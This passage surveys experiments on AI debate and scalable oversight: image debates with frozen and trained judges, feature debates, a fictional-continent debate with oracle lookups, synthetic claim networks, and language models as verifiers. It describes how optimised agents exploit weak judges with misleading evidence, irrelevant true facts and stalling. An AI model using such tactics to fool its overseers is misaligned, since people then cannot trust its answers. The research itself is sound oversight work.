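An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the image is a 4, and over all masks the judge gives 4 an average probability of 50% and 9 an average of 25%. A consultant that shows random cells does best by choosing 4. But if the most convincing mask for a 9 raises the judge's probability of 9 to 99.9%, and the most convincing mask for a 4 raises its probability of 4 to only 99.5%, a consultant at full strength chooses 9, because it has found a rare set of cells on which the judge is confidently wrong.

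Debate's answer accuracy stays close to its starting point, and at full strength it is between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the average over all masks. The first debater controls only half of the cells, and the opponent, which also sees the whole image, uses the other half to lower the judge's confidence. This makes a misleading combination of four cells much harder to put together.

At full strength, debate beats consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points, but mostly because consultancy gets worse. If both sides in the debate are equally strong and the experimenter picks the best strength for each protocol, the advantage shrinks to between 0.4 and 2.9 points. Debate also never beats the average over all masks by more than 2.9 points. On whitened FashionMNIST, where debate does best, it is still more than 20 points less accurate than the strong classifier.

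Which comparison matters depends on whether a developer can limit the agents' strength. Without the answer key, nobody can tell when more strength starts to do harm, and training usually pushes a system towards higher scores. A protocol whose results hold up under that pressure is useful even if its best result is no better than another's. But a comparison at full strength alone can overstate debate's advantage. *my personal research agenda version 1* reports MNIST experiments in which debate recovered about 95% of a strong classifier's accuracy and consultancy about 90%, and presents this as support for the basic set-up. The gap on MNIST in the frozen-judge experiment is about the same size, but most of it disappears when the consultant is weaker.

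The experimenters would not have noticed the decline by tracking judge accuracy. On five of the six variants, the judge's own verdicts under consultancy became more accurate as the consultant got stronger, because a stronger consultant showed more informative cells. Their accuracy peaked 78% to 95% of the way to full strength and then fell. On MNIST, it rose throughout, even though the consultant's answers were getting slightly worse.

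When the opponent was stronger than the first debater, the first debater's answers became slightly more accurate on nearly every variant. But the judge's verdicts got worse, because the opponent chose cells to confuse the judge about the first debater's claim.

### Training the judge on the game

The theorems about debate assume a judge whose only weakness is limited computing time. A judge trained only on random masks has another weakness, because it doesn't account for somebody having chosen the cells. If debate helps such a judge, it may do so for the reason given in the theorems or only because the opponent makes the judge harder to fool. The experimenters therefore also trained judges on the plays that each protocol produces.

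At each training step, the agents search for their best play against the current judge. The judge classifies the image from the resulting cells, and its weights are then adjusted to make the true label more likely. Only the judge learns, since the agents have no weights of their own, and the experimenters had no trouble with unstable training.

Training the judge requires the true labels, which is why it was left untrained in 2018. The experimenters accept that this isn't a realistic way to oversee a superhuman system, but they use it to test whether debate still has an advantage once the judge understands the game.

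Searching every line of play after each update would take too long, so each protocol is limited to 1,296 lines of play per image. The consultant picks the best of 1,296 random masks. In two-turn debate, the first debater considers 36 pairs of cells and 36 replies to each. In four-turn debate, the debaters consider six cells at each turn, which also gives 1,296 lines of play.

The trained-judge experiments compare three scoring rules.

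- Asymmetric: the opponent names no class and only tries to lower the judge's probability for the first debater's class. This is the rule in the frozen-judge experiments. It makes criticism cheap, because the opponent never has to offer anything better, and the judge may end up underconfident in good answers.
- Symmetric: the opponent also names a class, straight after the first debater, and tries to get a higher score for it than the first debater's class gets.
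- Opponent last: the opponent names its class only after all four cells are visible.

Under the symmetric rule, the opponent may name the same class as the first debater. Suppose the image is a 3 and the first debater says so. If the opponent says "8" and both sides play well, the judge might assign a probability of 70% to 3 and 20% to 8, so the opponent loses. If the opponent also says "3", the two scores are equal whatever the cells show. The opponent therefore agrees, and then neither side gains by revealing a useful cell.

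The opponent-last rule avoids this because the opponent can't force a draw in advance. While cells are still being revealed, the first debater needs evidence for its class, and the opponent looks for evidence that favours a rival class. The opponent chooses the first debater's class only if no rival class ends up ahead.

The experimenters could have prevented the draw by requiring different answers. But they want to allow agreement, as the original proposal for debate did, because nobody has a reliable test of whether two free-form answers really differ. For example, two reports can recommend the same thing in different words.

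### Results with trained judges

The table gives the results on MNIST. In one design the judge sees only the four cells, as in 2018, and in the other it also sees which classes the agents named.

| Protocol | Classes hidden: judge accuracy | Classes hidden: answer accuracy | Classes shown: judge accuracy | Classes shown: answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | 95.8% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
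| Two-turn debate, asymmetric | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| Two-turn debate, symmetric | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Two-turn debate, opponent last | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Four-turn debate, asymmetric | 85.2% | 86.8% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Four-turn debate, symmetric | 58.6% | 88.6% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Four-turn debate, opponent last | 81.4% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 88.8% |

No version of debate clearly beats consultancy here. MNIST leaves little room for improvement because the consultant's answers are already about 95% accurate. Whitened FashionMNIST leaves much more, since consultancy with the classes shown reaches only 75.5%, compared with the strong classifier's 97.0%. In the same setting, two-turn debate reaches between 75.4% and 76.2%, and four-turn debate between 65.5% and 67.5%. The best debate result is 0.8 points above consultancy, but the standard error of such a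 difference is about 0.6 points with 10,000 test images, so it could easily be due to chance.

The effect of the symmetric rule is clearest when the classes are hidden from the judge. The first debater's answers are still 93.8% accurate in the two-turn version, because a wrong answer would let the opponent win with a better one. But the judge recognises only 58.4% of the digits, slightly fewer than a judge shown random cells, because the debaters usually agree and have no reason to show it anything useful. When the judge can see the classes, it can read the answer from them, and the debaters' lack of incentive no longer lowers its accuracy.

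The opponent-last rule produces informative cells, with judge accuracy of 87.8% in the two-turn version. Answers under this rule are less accurate than under the other two when the classes are hidden, and about equally accurate when they are shown. The experimenters recommend the rule for tests with language models, but the case for it rests on the debaters' incentives, since the measured accuracies don't favour it.

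When the judge can see the classes, judge accuracy and answer accuracy are almost identical in every row. The judge has learned to adopt the first debater's claim nearly every time. It is still more confident in some combinations of claim and cells than in others, and without these differences the agent would have no incentive to tell the truth. The agent makes the claim that gets the most confidence, so the judge can agree with nearly every claim it receives.

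To test whether the judge uses the structure of the debate, the experimenters trained more judges on the same kind of play but shuffled the cells, so the judges couldn't tell which debater had revealed each one. When the classes were hidden and scoring was asymmetric, shuffling lowered judge accuracy from 92.3% to 87.0% in two-turn debate and from 85.2% to 73.7% in four-turn debate. But the judge may have been using the information about who revealed each cell only to guess which class the first debater had named. When the classes were shown, shuffling made little difference.

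The experimenters couldn't explain why four-turn debate did worse than two-turn debate. The search budget may be part of the reason, because an equal number of plays may not give every protocol an equally strong search. Each player in a four-turn debate chooses from only six random cells at a time, while the consultant chooses from 1,296 complete masks. In the frozen-judge experiments, which searched every line of play, two-turn and four-turn debate did almost equally well. If the search budget does have this effect, it would also put two-turn debate at some disadvantage to consultancy.

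More search by the consultant improves answer accuracy when the judge is trained against that consultant, but lowers it when the judge is frozen. In a separate run on whitened FashionMNIST, letting the consultant choose from 1,296 masks instead of 324 raised accuracy with a trained judge from 73.6% to 76.6%. On CIFAR10, an increase from 144 masks to 1,296 raised it from 44.9% to 47.0%. A trained judge can learn not to trust the misleading masks, and then benefits from the better selection of useful ones.

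Training helps only if it gives the judge the right task. The experimenters tried a judge that estimated whether the first debater's class was correct, instead of naming the class. Answer accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance, for ten of the 13 judges trained this way, and the best of the other three reached only 20.4%. Yet the judges' training error fell steadily. If the claims are nearly always wrong, a judge can do well at this task by rejecting nearly all of them, but its scores then give the agent no reason to prefer the right class. The experimenters recommend training the judge to assign a probability to each possible answer, but say they don't know how to extend this to open-ended questions.

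### Why the opponent helped only the frozen judge

The experimenters conclude that the opponent in these games mainly stops the first debater from exploiting the judge. When the judge is frozen, the opponent keeps the first debater from using the rare masks on which the judge is confidently wrong. Training the judge on the game removes much of this weakness, and debate then loses its advantage.

The theorems suggest a different benefit. Consultancy resembles their case in which one system presents a certificate, and two-turn debate resembles the case in which an opponent then replies. The first debater would prove a class by showing two cells that make the judge accept it whatever two cells the opponent adds. If such proofs were useful for recognising images, a trained judge should benefit more from two-turn debate than from consultancy, but these small networks did not.

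The comparison may put debate at a disadvantage, because the opponent chooses two of the four cells and tries to choose unhelpful ones, which is a large loss when there are so few. The experimenters think a good protocol should still do better with the same amount of evidence, but they suggest trying a version in which the first debater reveals three cells and the opponent one. They also don't rule out a different result with larger judges or more complex images.

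Random evidence is also unusually useful in image tasks. Four random cells of a digit usually point weakly towards the right answer, so averaging over all masks works well and debate can add little. Random lines from a book would rarely help anyone answer a particular question about it, and averaging can even reduce accuracy if people who read random excerpts tend towards the same wrong answer. On such questions, the zero-strength baseline would be much weaker, so either protocol could beat it more easily.

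The experimenters advise checking whether the consultant's highest-scoring answer is false before comparing the two protocols. If honesty gets the best score in consultancy, an opponent has no deception to expose, and any difference between the protocols comes from how the systems learn.

### Limited information and limited computing

The image game mainly limits what the judge can see. The experimenters argue that debate should help more when the judge has the evidence but lacks the computing time to draw conclusions from it. A judge with unlimited computing time could work out anything a debater might argue from the four visible cells, so arguments would not help it.

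That argument holds for conclusions drawn from the visible cells, but debaters can also make statements about what the judge can't see. In the odd-or-even debate, the claimant describes parts of the string that the judge never reads, and the judge needs only one bit to catch a lie. In the game with cats and dogs, a statement about a hidden pixel counts as evidence because the opponent could reveal that pixel. In both games, statements help a judge that lacks information, as long as a debater can lose by making a false one.

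The 2026 agents could only reveal cells, so a further test added a one-bit message to each cell. The agents chose the bits along with the cells, and the judge had to learn what the bits meant. The debates used the opponent-last rule, and the judge saw the classes. Each version with messages had a counterpart without them that searched the same number of masks. The table gives answer accuracy.

| Protocol | Whitened FashionMNIST, no messages | Whitened FashionMNIST, with messages | CIFAR10, no messages | CIFAR10, with messages |
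|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 73.6% | 72.5% | 44.9% | 44.7% |
| Two-turn debate | 71.6% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 45.7% |
| Four-turn debate | 63.8% | 63.8% | 44.0% | 44.3% |

The messages made almost no difference. The agents used them and the judge took them into account, but the bits mostly repeated the class the first debater had named, which the judge could already see. Each bit carried 4 to 152 times as much information about the named class as it added about the true class.

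This is weak evidence about arguments in general. Four bits are barely enough to name one of ten classes, and in debate the first debater controls only two of them. Training may also have failed to find a better use of the bits. Above all, the bits had no agreed meaning at the start, so a debater couldn't use one to make a definite statement about a hidden cell, and the opponent couldn't show that a bit was false.

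## Invented worlds of facts and arguments

In the image games, the experimenters could choose how many pixels the judge saw but not how much each pixel revealed about the digit. Experimenters who invent the world can control both, because they decide which facts exist, how the facts bear on the question, and how many the judge may learn. Researchers have built such worlds from lists of numbers, descriptions of fictional countries and random networks of claims.

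### Worlds made of features

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) defines feature debate, a game based on the 2018 digit debate. A world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, like the brightness of a pixel. The question asks for the value of f, a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the features. For a yes-or-no question, f is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

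1. Chance draws a world from a distribution that the judge knows, and both debaters see the whole world.
2. Each debater answers with a number, without seeing the other's answer.
3. The debaters take turns revealing one feature each. After N rounds, the judge has learned 2N features.
4. The judge calculates the average value of f over all worlds that fit those features. The debater whose answer is closer to this average wins by the difference between the two distances.

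Debaters can't misreport a feature, because the judge could look up a disputed one and penalise the liar. The judge also makes no calculation mistakes. Its main limitation is the number of features it can take in.

If f depends on N features or fewer, the best answers are true, because either debater alone can reveal all the relevant features. If f depends on N + 1 features, the debate can fail completely, as it does for two kinds of question.

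The first is a conjunction, such as whether all ten parts of a machine are sound. Each part independently has a one-half chance of being sound. If any part is faulty, the honest debater reveals it and the judge is certain after one move. If all ten are sound, the honest debater has to reveal every one, while the opponent reveals irrelevant features. The judge's belief that the machine is sound starts at 1 in 1,024 and doubles with each sound part it sees. After five rounds it is 1 in 32, so a debater who answers "3%" beats one who gives the true answer, "100%". The result is even worse if features can take any value between 0 and 1 and a part is sound only at exactly 1. Each unseen part then has zero probability of being sound, so the judge's estimate stays at zero until it has seen all ten.

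The other is exclusive-or, which is the odd-or-even question again. Suppose four features are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so f is 1 because the number of ones is odd. Before the debate, the judge's belief in "odd" is one half. After the judge sees the first 1, the total is odd only if the other three features contain an even number of ones, which is true of four of their eight possible combinations. After it sees the 0, the remaining two features must contain an even number of ones, which is true of two of their four combinations. After it sees the next 1, the last feature must be 1, which has a probability of one half. The judge therefore stays at one half until it sees the last feature, and then becomes certain.

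A debater can keep the judge's belief at one half by never revealing a relevant feature, unless the opponent has enough turns to reveal them all. If the opponent has too few turns, the best answer is "one half", because it is at distance 0 from the judge's final belief, while the truthful answer is at distance 0.5 and loses. For a string of 1,024 bits, a feature debate needs 1,024 rounds, whereas the halving debate needed only ten splits and one bit of the string because its claimant could make statements about whole halves.

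The judge can also be confident in a belief that the next revealed feature reverses. Suppose the question is whether ten features add up to an odd number, and each feature has a 1% chance of being 1 and is otherwise 0. The judge starts with a 9% belief in "odd". When a debater reveals a 1, the belief jumps to 92%, because the judge expects the remaining features to be 0. A second 1 lowers it to 7%. If all ten features are 1, the judge sides with whichever debater revealed the most recent feature.

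Debaters can also stall. Kovařík and Carey add an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix to the question. Together, these leave the true answer unchanged. When a dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal the fix. If the fix has several features, answering a single objection takes several turns.

### What the judge could infer from silence

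The judge in a feature debate updates as if the features it sees had been chosen at random. Kovařík and Carey state this simplification in a footnote, and it accounts for much of the failure on conjunctions. A judge that knew both debaters play to win could settle the question in one round. If any part of the machine were faulty, the debater who says it isn't sound would reveal that part immediately. If this debater talks about irrelevant features instead, the judge can conclude that every part is sound.

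Silence does not help with the odd-or-even question, because no single feature favours either side. The two failures therefore have different causes. A better judge would overcome the first, but overcoming the second requires giving the debaters a richer language.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that the judge can check for debates that go wrong by running a debate in both speaking orders and comparing the outcomes. If the order matters a lot, the answers are probably far from the truth, as in the case where the judge's belief jumps back and forth. But the test misses other failures. In the odd-or-even debate with equally likely bits, the judge's belief ends at one half whoever speaks last, so the order makes no difference even though the answer is as uninformative as possible.

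They also identify two kinds of question for which short debates work better. In the first, each feature is independent evidence for or against a claim, like different people's replies to a survey. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so good debaters reveal their strongest evidence first. Suppose the odds start even, the evidence in favour multiplies them by 8, 2 and 2, and the evidence against divides them by 4, 4 and 4. The odds are 2 to 1 in favour after one round, even after two, and 2 to 1 against after all three. A judge who saw only the first round would lean the wrong way, but would know that the result was not settled, because the first argument against divided the odds by 4 and two more could divide them by up to 16.

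In the other kind of question, the debaters reveal features one binary digit at a time, and later features matter less. If changing feature i from 0 to 1 shifts f by at most L/2ⁱ, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋. When L is 1, the error after 100 rounds is at most about 0.001, even if f depends on infinitely many features.

So the same judge and the same rules can give excellent or useless results, depending on how the features determine the answer. The distribution of worlds also matters. All ten parts of the machine are sound in only one world in 1,024, so a judge that always answered "unsound" would rarely be wrong. But Kovařík and Carey point out that a judge that is mistaken about which worlds are common might encounter these exceptions very often.

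### Three fictional continents

An experiment published in 2026 replaced the lists of numbers with text. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three descriptions, each about a page long, of the states, political systems and history of a fictional continent. The experimenter then generated 106 questions that require combining several facts and leave some room for interpretation, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question asks whether a blockade strengthened or weakened the economy of a league of states. The correct answer is that it strengthened the league, which learned to smelt iron while its rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer, that the blockade weakened the league, is based on the cost of developing iron and the rival's continued control of the mountain passes.

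Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B debated each question, one arguing for the correct answer and the other for the wrong one. Both had the description, and each made three statements. The judge read the debate without the description, as in experiments that hide a reading passage from the judge. It could then submit a fixed number of assertions to an oracle, another copy of the same model that also had the description. The oracle was supposed to answer "yes" if the description supported an assertion, "no" if the description contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise.

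This design separates a judge's lack of facts from its lack of skill. One judge was Llama 3.3 70B, the same model as the debaters, so it was as capable as they were and lacked only the facts. The other judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, lacked both. The table gives the percentage of debates that the dishonest debater won and the number of wins each percentage implies.

| Lookups allowed | Debates per judge | 70B judge | 8B judge |
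|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 318 | 1.9% (6) | 18.6% (59) |
| 1 | 318 | 8.8% (28) | 21.4% (68) |
| 2 | 318 | 9.4% (30) | 26.1% (83) |
| 5 | 318 | 5.3% (17) | 23.0% (73) |
| 20 | 39 | 0.0% (0) | – |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five lookups than with none. The experimenter did not test the 8B judge with 20 lookups because the questions and replies exceeded the model's context window.

### How firm the numbers are

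The 318 debates cover 106 questions, with three debates on each, so they aren't independent. If a question is hard to argue honestly, the judge may get all three debates wrong. At worst, the three debates on a question always have the same outcome, and the 318 debates provide no more information than 106 would.

For the 70B judge, the rise from no lookups to one or two is about four standard errors if the debates are independent and a little over two in the pessimistic case, so it is probably real, at least for these three continents. The rise at five lookups is less certain, at 1.4 to 2.4 standard errors. The 8B judge's largest rise, at two lookups, is only 1.3 to 2.3 standard errors, so its results are compatible with lookups making no difference.

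The zero error rate at 20 lookups is also weak evidence. If the true error rate were still 5.3%, a judge would get 39 debates right in a row about one time in eight.

Because both judges read the same debates at every budget, a better analysis could count how many verdicts changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. The reported results give only the totals, but the experimenter has published the verdicts.

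The difference between the judges is much clearer than the effect of the lookups. With no lookups, the 8B judge was wrong almost ten times as often as the 70B judge, a difference of at least four standard errors even in the pessimistic case. But this result doesn't show whether the cause is the gap between judge and debaters or the weakness of the 8B model itself. The experimenter also leaves this question open.

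### Wrong replies and true but useless ones

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without lookups and incorrectly with them. There were two main causes.

- Oracle error: the judge checked a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle said "no". This explained about 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes.
- Bad use of a true fact: the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge took this as a sign that the debater was right overall. This explained about 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes.

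In one oracle error, the judge asked whether the description stated that a government had paid a fine of iron "without dispute". The description included the payment but did not mention a dispute. The oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which made an honest debater appear to be lying.

Mistakes of this kind would disappear if the world were a table of facts instead of a page of prose, because a program could then act as the oracle and answer every lookup correctly. Real databases and human fact-checkers also make errors, but an experiment that includes such errors should set their rate deliberately.

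Mistakes with true facts reveal more about the verifier. A judge that weighed evidence correctly could not, on average, do worse after learning a true fact, because it could ignore the fact if it was irrelevant. These judges lacked the skill to choose useful questions or to see how little the replies proved. They could also check only the assertions that the debaters had made, so a dishonest debater can include many accurate but irrelevant details, hoping the judge will check one of them.

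The experiment shows that judges sometimes misuse true facts, but it does not establish that true facts alone make judges less accurate on balance. With two lookups, the 70B judge made 24 more mistakes than with none, a rise of 7.5 points. If the oracle's errors caused about 60% of the new mistakes, a perfect oracle would reduce the rise to roughly 3 points, which is within the range of chance. True facts led to most of the 8B judge's new mistakes, but its overall rise may be due to chance.

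*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) isolates the judge's share of the errors more cleanly by giving ten language models identical packets of evidence on the same claims. On 215 claims that the reference labels marked as supported or refuted, the models declined to decide between 17 and 82 times. A model with 9 billion parameters declined least often, while Qwen models with 27 and 122 billion parameters declined 37 and 28 times. However, at least seven of the ten models declined on the same 26 claims, so some of the labels or packets may have been unclear. Failing to decide is also a different kind of error from being persuaded of something false.

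### A judge that hardly needed the facts

The 70B judge got 98.1% of debates right without any lookups, which is surprising because it had no prior information about the continent. Lookups could do far more harm than good, since there were only six mistakes to correct and 312 correct verdicts to spoil. Any source of information that misled the judge in more than 2% of debates would have lowered its overall accuracy.

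Either the debates or the answers must have revealed which answer was correct. In the blockade debate, the honest debater cited iron output and lost tolls. The dishonest debater did not deny these facts, but called them misleading or temporary. A judge can see which side has the better case from an exchange like this, and has little to gain by looking up facts that both sides accept. Language models may also argue less convincingly for a position they don't hold. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports such an effect on subjective questions, though it could not measure whether judges reached correct verdicts.

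The experiment has no condition in which the judge sees only the question and the two answers. In the blockade example, the correct answer includes a date and a percentage, while the wrong answer has no figures. If this is common, a judge could do well by choosing the more specific answer. The dishonest debater was also a model instructed to argue for a given answer, not trained to win, and the experimenter suggests looking for more effective strategies. A debater that had learned to invent precise figures would probably make judging without lookups much harder, and the judge could then use lookups to catch its false statements.

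### Random networks of claims

Descriptions of continents are still short enough for a person to read. A 2026 proposal, synthetic scalable oversight, drops text so that worlds can be far larger. A computer generates a random network of claims, and very small neural networks learn to act in it. The aim is to learn how oversight protocols behave as problems grow, without training a language model for each test.

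The researchers have run this only for collaboration in mathematics, in four steps.

1. Choose a model of the problem. The network contains theorems, and each has a true and a false version. A weighted link between two versions indicates how much a proof of one would help to prove the other. The program fixes in advance which theorems are true, hides this from the agents, and marks some theorems as targets for them to prove or disprove.
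2. Choose how to draw the network at random. The researchers used the Barabási–Albert model, in which a new theorem is more likely to link to theorems that already have many links. A few theorems become central and most stay peripheral. The program then draws the truth values and the strengths of the links together, so that a theorem that strongly follows from a true one is likely to be true.
3. Train the agents by reinforcement learning. An agent sees only a few theorems at a time. It can try to prove one, propose a new one or estimate whether one is true, and it can publish what it finds. The program determines from the network whether each attempt succeeds.
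4. Search automatically for a better reward rule. The rule is itself a neural network, with fewer than 500 parameters. For every agent and every published statement, it keeps three numbers as a record, updates them from what the agents do and signal, and pays out rewards.

The agents' networks had fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, millions of times smaller than a language model. Dozens of complete training runs took minutes on a machine with eight graphics processors, so the researchers could try about 4,000 reward rules. They used an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of rules and varies the successful ones. The best rule led agents to prove targets faster than three rules designed by hand: a shared reward for every proven target, a prediction market, and a payment for proving any statement at all. Nobody yet knows how the best rule works, because it is encoded in the parameters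 of a network.

This result is about coordination. The agents prove theorems in a simulation of Lean, where only correct proofs count, so no weak verifier has to decide whether to believe them. The result shows that an automated search over rules is feasible and takes few resources, but it is not evidence about how a judge's limits affect debate.

### The proposed debates

The researchers also describe how to model debates in the same way, but they have not run these versions. In the simplest, every node is a claim, and the links represent how the judge thinks the claims affect one another. The debaters see the whole network and take turns adding claims to the transcript. The judge sees only the transcript and calculates from it how likely the disputed claim is to be true. The ground truth is the probability the judge would calculate from the whole network.

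Suppose the dispute is over whether a crane is safe, and the judge has no opinion at first. One debater adds the claim that the crane passed an inspection, which the judge considers 90% likely. The judge would put the chance that the crane is safe at 80% if it passed and 20% if it did not, so the judge now believes it is safe with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The network also contains a claim that someone forged the inspection report, which would lower the judge's belief in the inspection to 10% and in the crane's safety to 26%. If the opponent adds this claim, the judge's final belief matches the ground truth. If the debate is too short or the opponent has to answer something else first, the judge is left wrongly believing that the crane is probably safe.

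Under this definition of ground truth, if the judge is wrong about how inspections relate to safety, its mistaken conclusion counts as correct. The model can therefore show the effect of seeing only part of the argument, but not of misunderstanding it. The judge also calculates probabilities without error, so its only limitation is the number of claims it sees, as in feature debates. Unlike the 2019 features, however, the claims can refer to one another. Kovařík and Carey had suggested using networks of connected claims, but warned that such networks require a lot of computation. A program can generate a network of any size, but calculating exact probabilities in a large, densely linked one may take far too long, leaving the experimenters without a ground truth.

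A more elaborate version limits how many claims the judge can rule on and lets the debaters send signals about each claim. An automated search would look for the debate rules that bring the final estimate closest to the ground truth. The researchers ask whether such a search could discover protocols like prover-estimator debate, although their rules are deterministic and that protocol uses randomness. In another version, some nodes are experiments with a cost. Agents argue about how the most important experiments will turn out and may run cheaper ones first. A rule scores well if it predicts the results of the most important experiments accurately at low cost.

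### Calibrating an invented world

One objection to all of these designs is that the results depend on how the designers built the world. Whether a feature debate succeeds depends on how the features combine. Judges answering questions about the fictional continents might have needed lookups more if the wrong answers had been more plausible. The researchers expect that a debate protocol tested on a network of claims could look excellent if arguments form tight clusters and terrible if they don't. They consider a realistic distribution both the most important part of the method and the hardest to achieve.

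Automated search makes this problem worse. A search over thousands of rules selects the one that works best on the generated networks, even if that rule relies on features that real arguments lack. The search optimises against the network generator, just as a strong consultant optimises against a frozen judge.

The researchers propose several sources of data for calibration. One is mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, whose links between theorems could be used to set the parameters of the random networks. But people choose what goes into such a library. It normally keeps one proof of each result, although mathematicians often learn from having several, and it leaves out the countless true statements that nobody would bother to record. These useless statements matter when comparing reward rules, because agents paid for any proof can collect payments for endless trivial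 theorems without approaching a target. That problem would not appear in a world where every theorem is worth proving.

Another option is to have language models write many statements relevant to a problem and judge how they are connected. This takes more resources but is less biased towards statements that people found valuable. The researchers also suggest comparing models of different strength on the same task. Weaker models tend to explore more irrelevant ideas before they finish, so the trend from strong to weak models might indicate which ideas are even less relevant.

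Whatever data it uses, the method needs to be tested against real debates. The researchers propose checking whether protocols rank in the same order in their simulated debates as in debates between language models on questions with known answers. A benchmark such as the one by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues could supply the rankings from language models. For mathematics, the researchers would also like the small trained agents to direct language models to do the proving and conjecturing. They have done neither, so it is unknown whether anything learned in these networks carries over to language models.

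Agreement on known questions would be encouraging, but it would cover only problems small enough for people to know the answers, and the synthetic networks are meant to predict what happens on much larger ones. Even with a mathematical proof about the networks, an experimenter would still have to assume that large bodies of argument have the same structure as small ones. The researchers note that a theorem about networks in which every pair of claims is equally likely to be linked might fail for networks with a few central claims.

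## Puzzles of adjustable size, and how well language models check them

In every protocol so far, the verifier has to check at least one step by itself. Experimenters can measure how reliably language models do this by giving them problems and proposed answers, without a debate or any other help. As before, the verifier can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one.

### Random logic puzzles

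Random 3-SAT is a standard puzzle of adjustable size. It consists of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A clause holds if at least one of its three parts is true. The task is to set every variable to true or false so that all the clauses hold. A generator draws the clauses at random, and the experimenter chooses the number of variables and the number of clauses per variable.

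A random formula with few clauses per variable almost always has a solution, and it is easy to find. Adding clauses makes a solution less likely, until almost no formula has one and contradictions soon appear. According to *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025), a random formula is equally likely to have a solution or not at about 4.27 clauses per variable. The hardest formulas are close to this ratio. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) found that the median number of guesses the solving program MiniSat made on formulas with 75 variables peaked there.

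A verifier can check a proposed solution to a formula with 50 variables and 213 clauses by confirming that each clause holds, which takes 213 steps however hard the solution was to find. But if the claim is that no solution exists, no known method gives a short proof for every formula, and trying every assignment would take 2⁵⁰ trials, about a quadrillion. MiniSat avoids most of these trials by ruling out many assignments at once, so the experimenter can still obtain the ground truth.

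As with the conference schedule, small error rates add up over many checks. If a verifier has an independent 1% chance of mistaking each satisfied clause for a violated one, it accepts a correct solution to this formula only 12% of the time.

A generator can make claims harder to check by alternating "for all" and "there exists". For example, the claim might be that for every setting of the first 25 variables, there exists a setting of the other 25 that satisfies all the clauses. Once the prover has supplied the second setting, checking one case takes 213 steps, but there are 2²⁵ cases, or about 34 million. An opponent can dispute the claim by naming a single setting of the first 25 variables, but the verifier must then check that none of the 34 million settings of the other 25 works. Each further alternation adds another layer, as each extra turn does in the theory of debate.

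Such formulas need a different generator, because in a random formula with 213 clauses, about 25 would contain only the first 25 variables. An opponent who sets those variables could violate any one of these clauses, so the claim would almost always be false for a trivial reason. Experiments on language models that verify alone have mostly used puzzles without alternation.

### GPT-4 as a verifier

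*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle for which a program could check any answer exactly.

| Puzzle | What makes an answer right | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | An expression using four given numbers equals 24 | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) |
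| Graph colouring | No link joins two points of the same colour | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) |
| Blocksworld | A plan for moving blocks is possible and reaches the goal | 18.6% (64 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | The same, with the names of objects and actions disguised | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) |

GPT-4 had low false acceptance rates for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld because it rejected nearly every answer, not because it checked carefully. It judged 72.4% of the colourings correctly, while a verifier that rejected all of them would have judged 76.4% correctly. Its criticisms often cited links that did not exist. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated correctly that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

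Stechly and colleagues also had GPT-4 revise its answers in response to its own criticism, for up to 15 rounds. The share of correct colourings fell from 16% to 2%. When an exact program checked the answers instead, the share rose to 38%.

They argue that checking need not be easier than solving for a language model that mostly retrieves text similar to what it has seen. But they report error rates by puzzle type, not size, so the results don't show how large a puzzle has to be before checking fails. GPT-4 is also far behind current models.

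### Difficulty, skill and the strength of the prover

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models, each as both prover and verifier, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it, with 64 attempts each. They checked answers with a program that compares mathematical expressions, and used a language model to find correct answers the program had missed.

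Verifiers rejected a larger share of correct answers on harder problems, but their acceptance of wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. This seems to be because they often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they rejected correct ones when their own were wrong. On hard problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of these false rejections. A model that solves the problem to check an answer gains little from tasks where answers can be checked in a few steps.

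The prover's strength mainly affected false acceptances. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger prover. The comparison used problems on which every prover made at least one mistake. Weak provers tended to contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while strong provers made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

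An invented example shows the effect on oversight. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of right answers from both provers. If the weak prover is right 40% of the time, 66% of its accepted answers are right, a gain of 26 points. If the strong prover is right 80% of the time, the figure is 82%, a gain of only two points.

A more capable verifier helped more on some problems than on others. Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

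- On problems that the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, it rose steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve problems.
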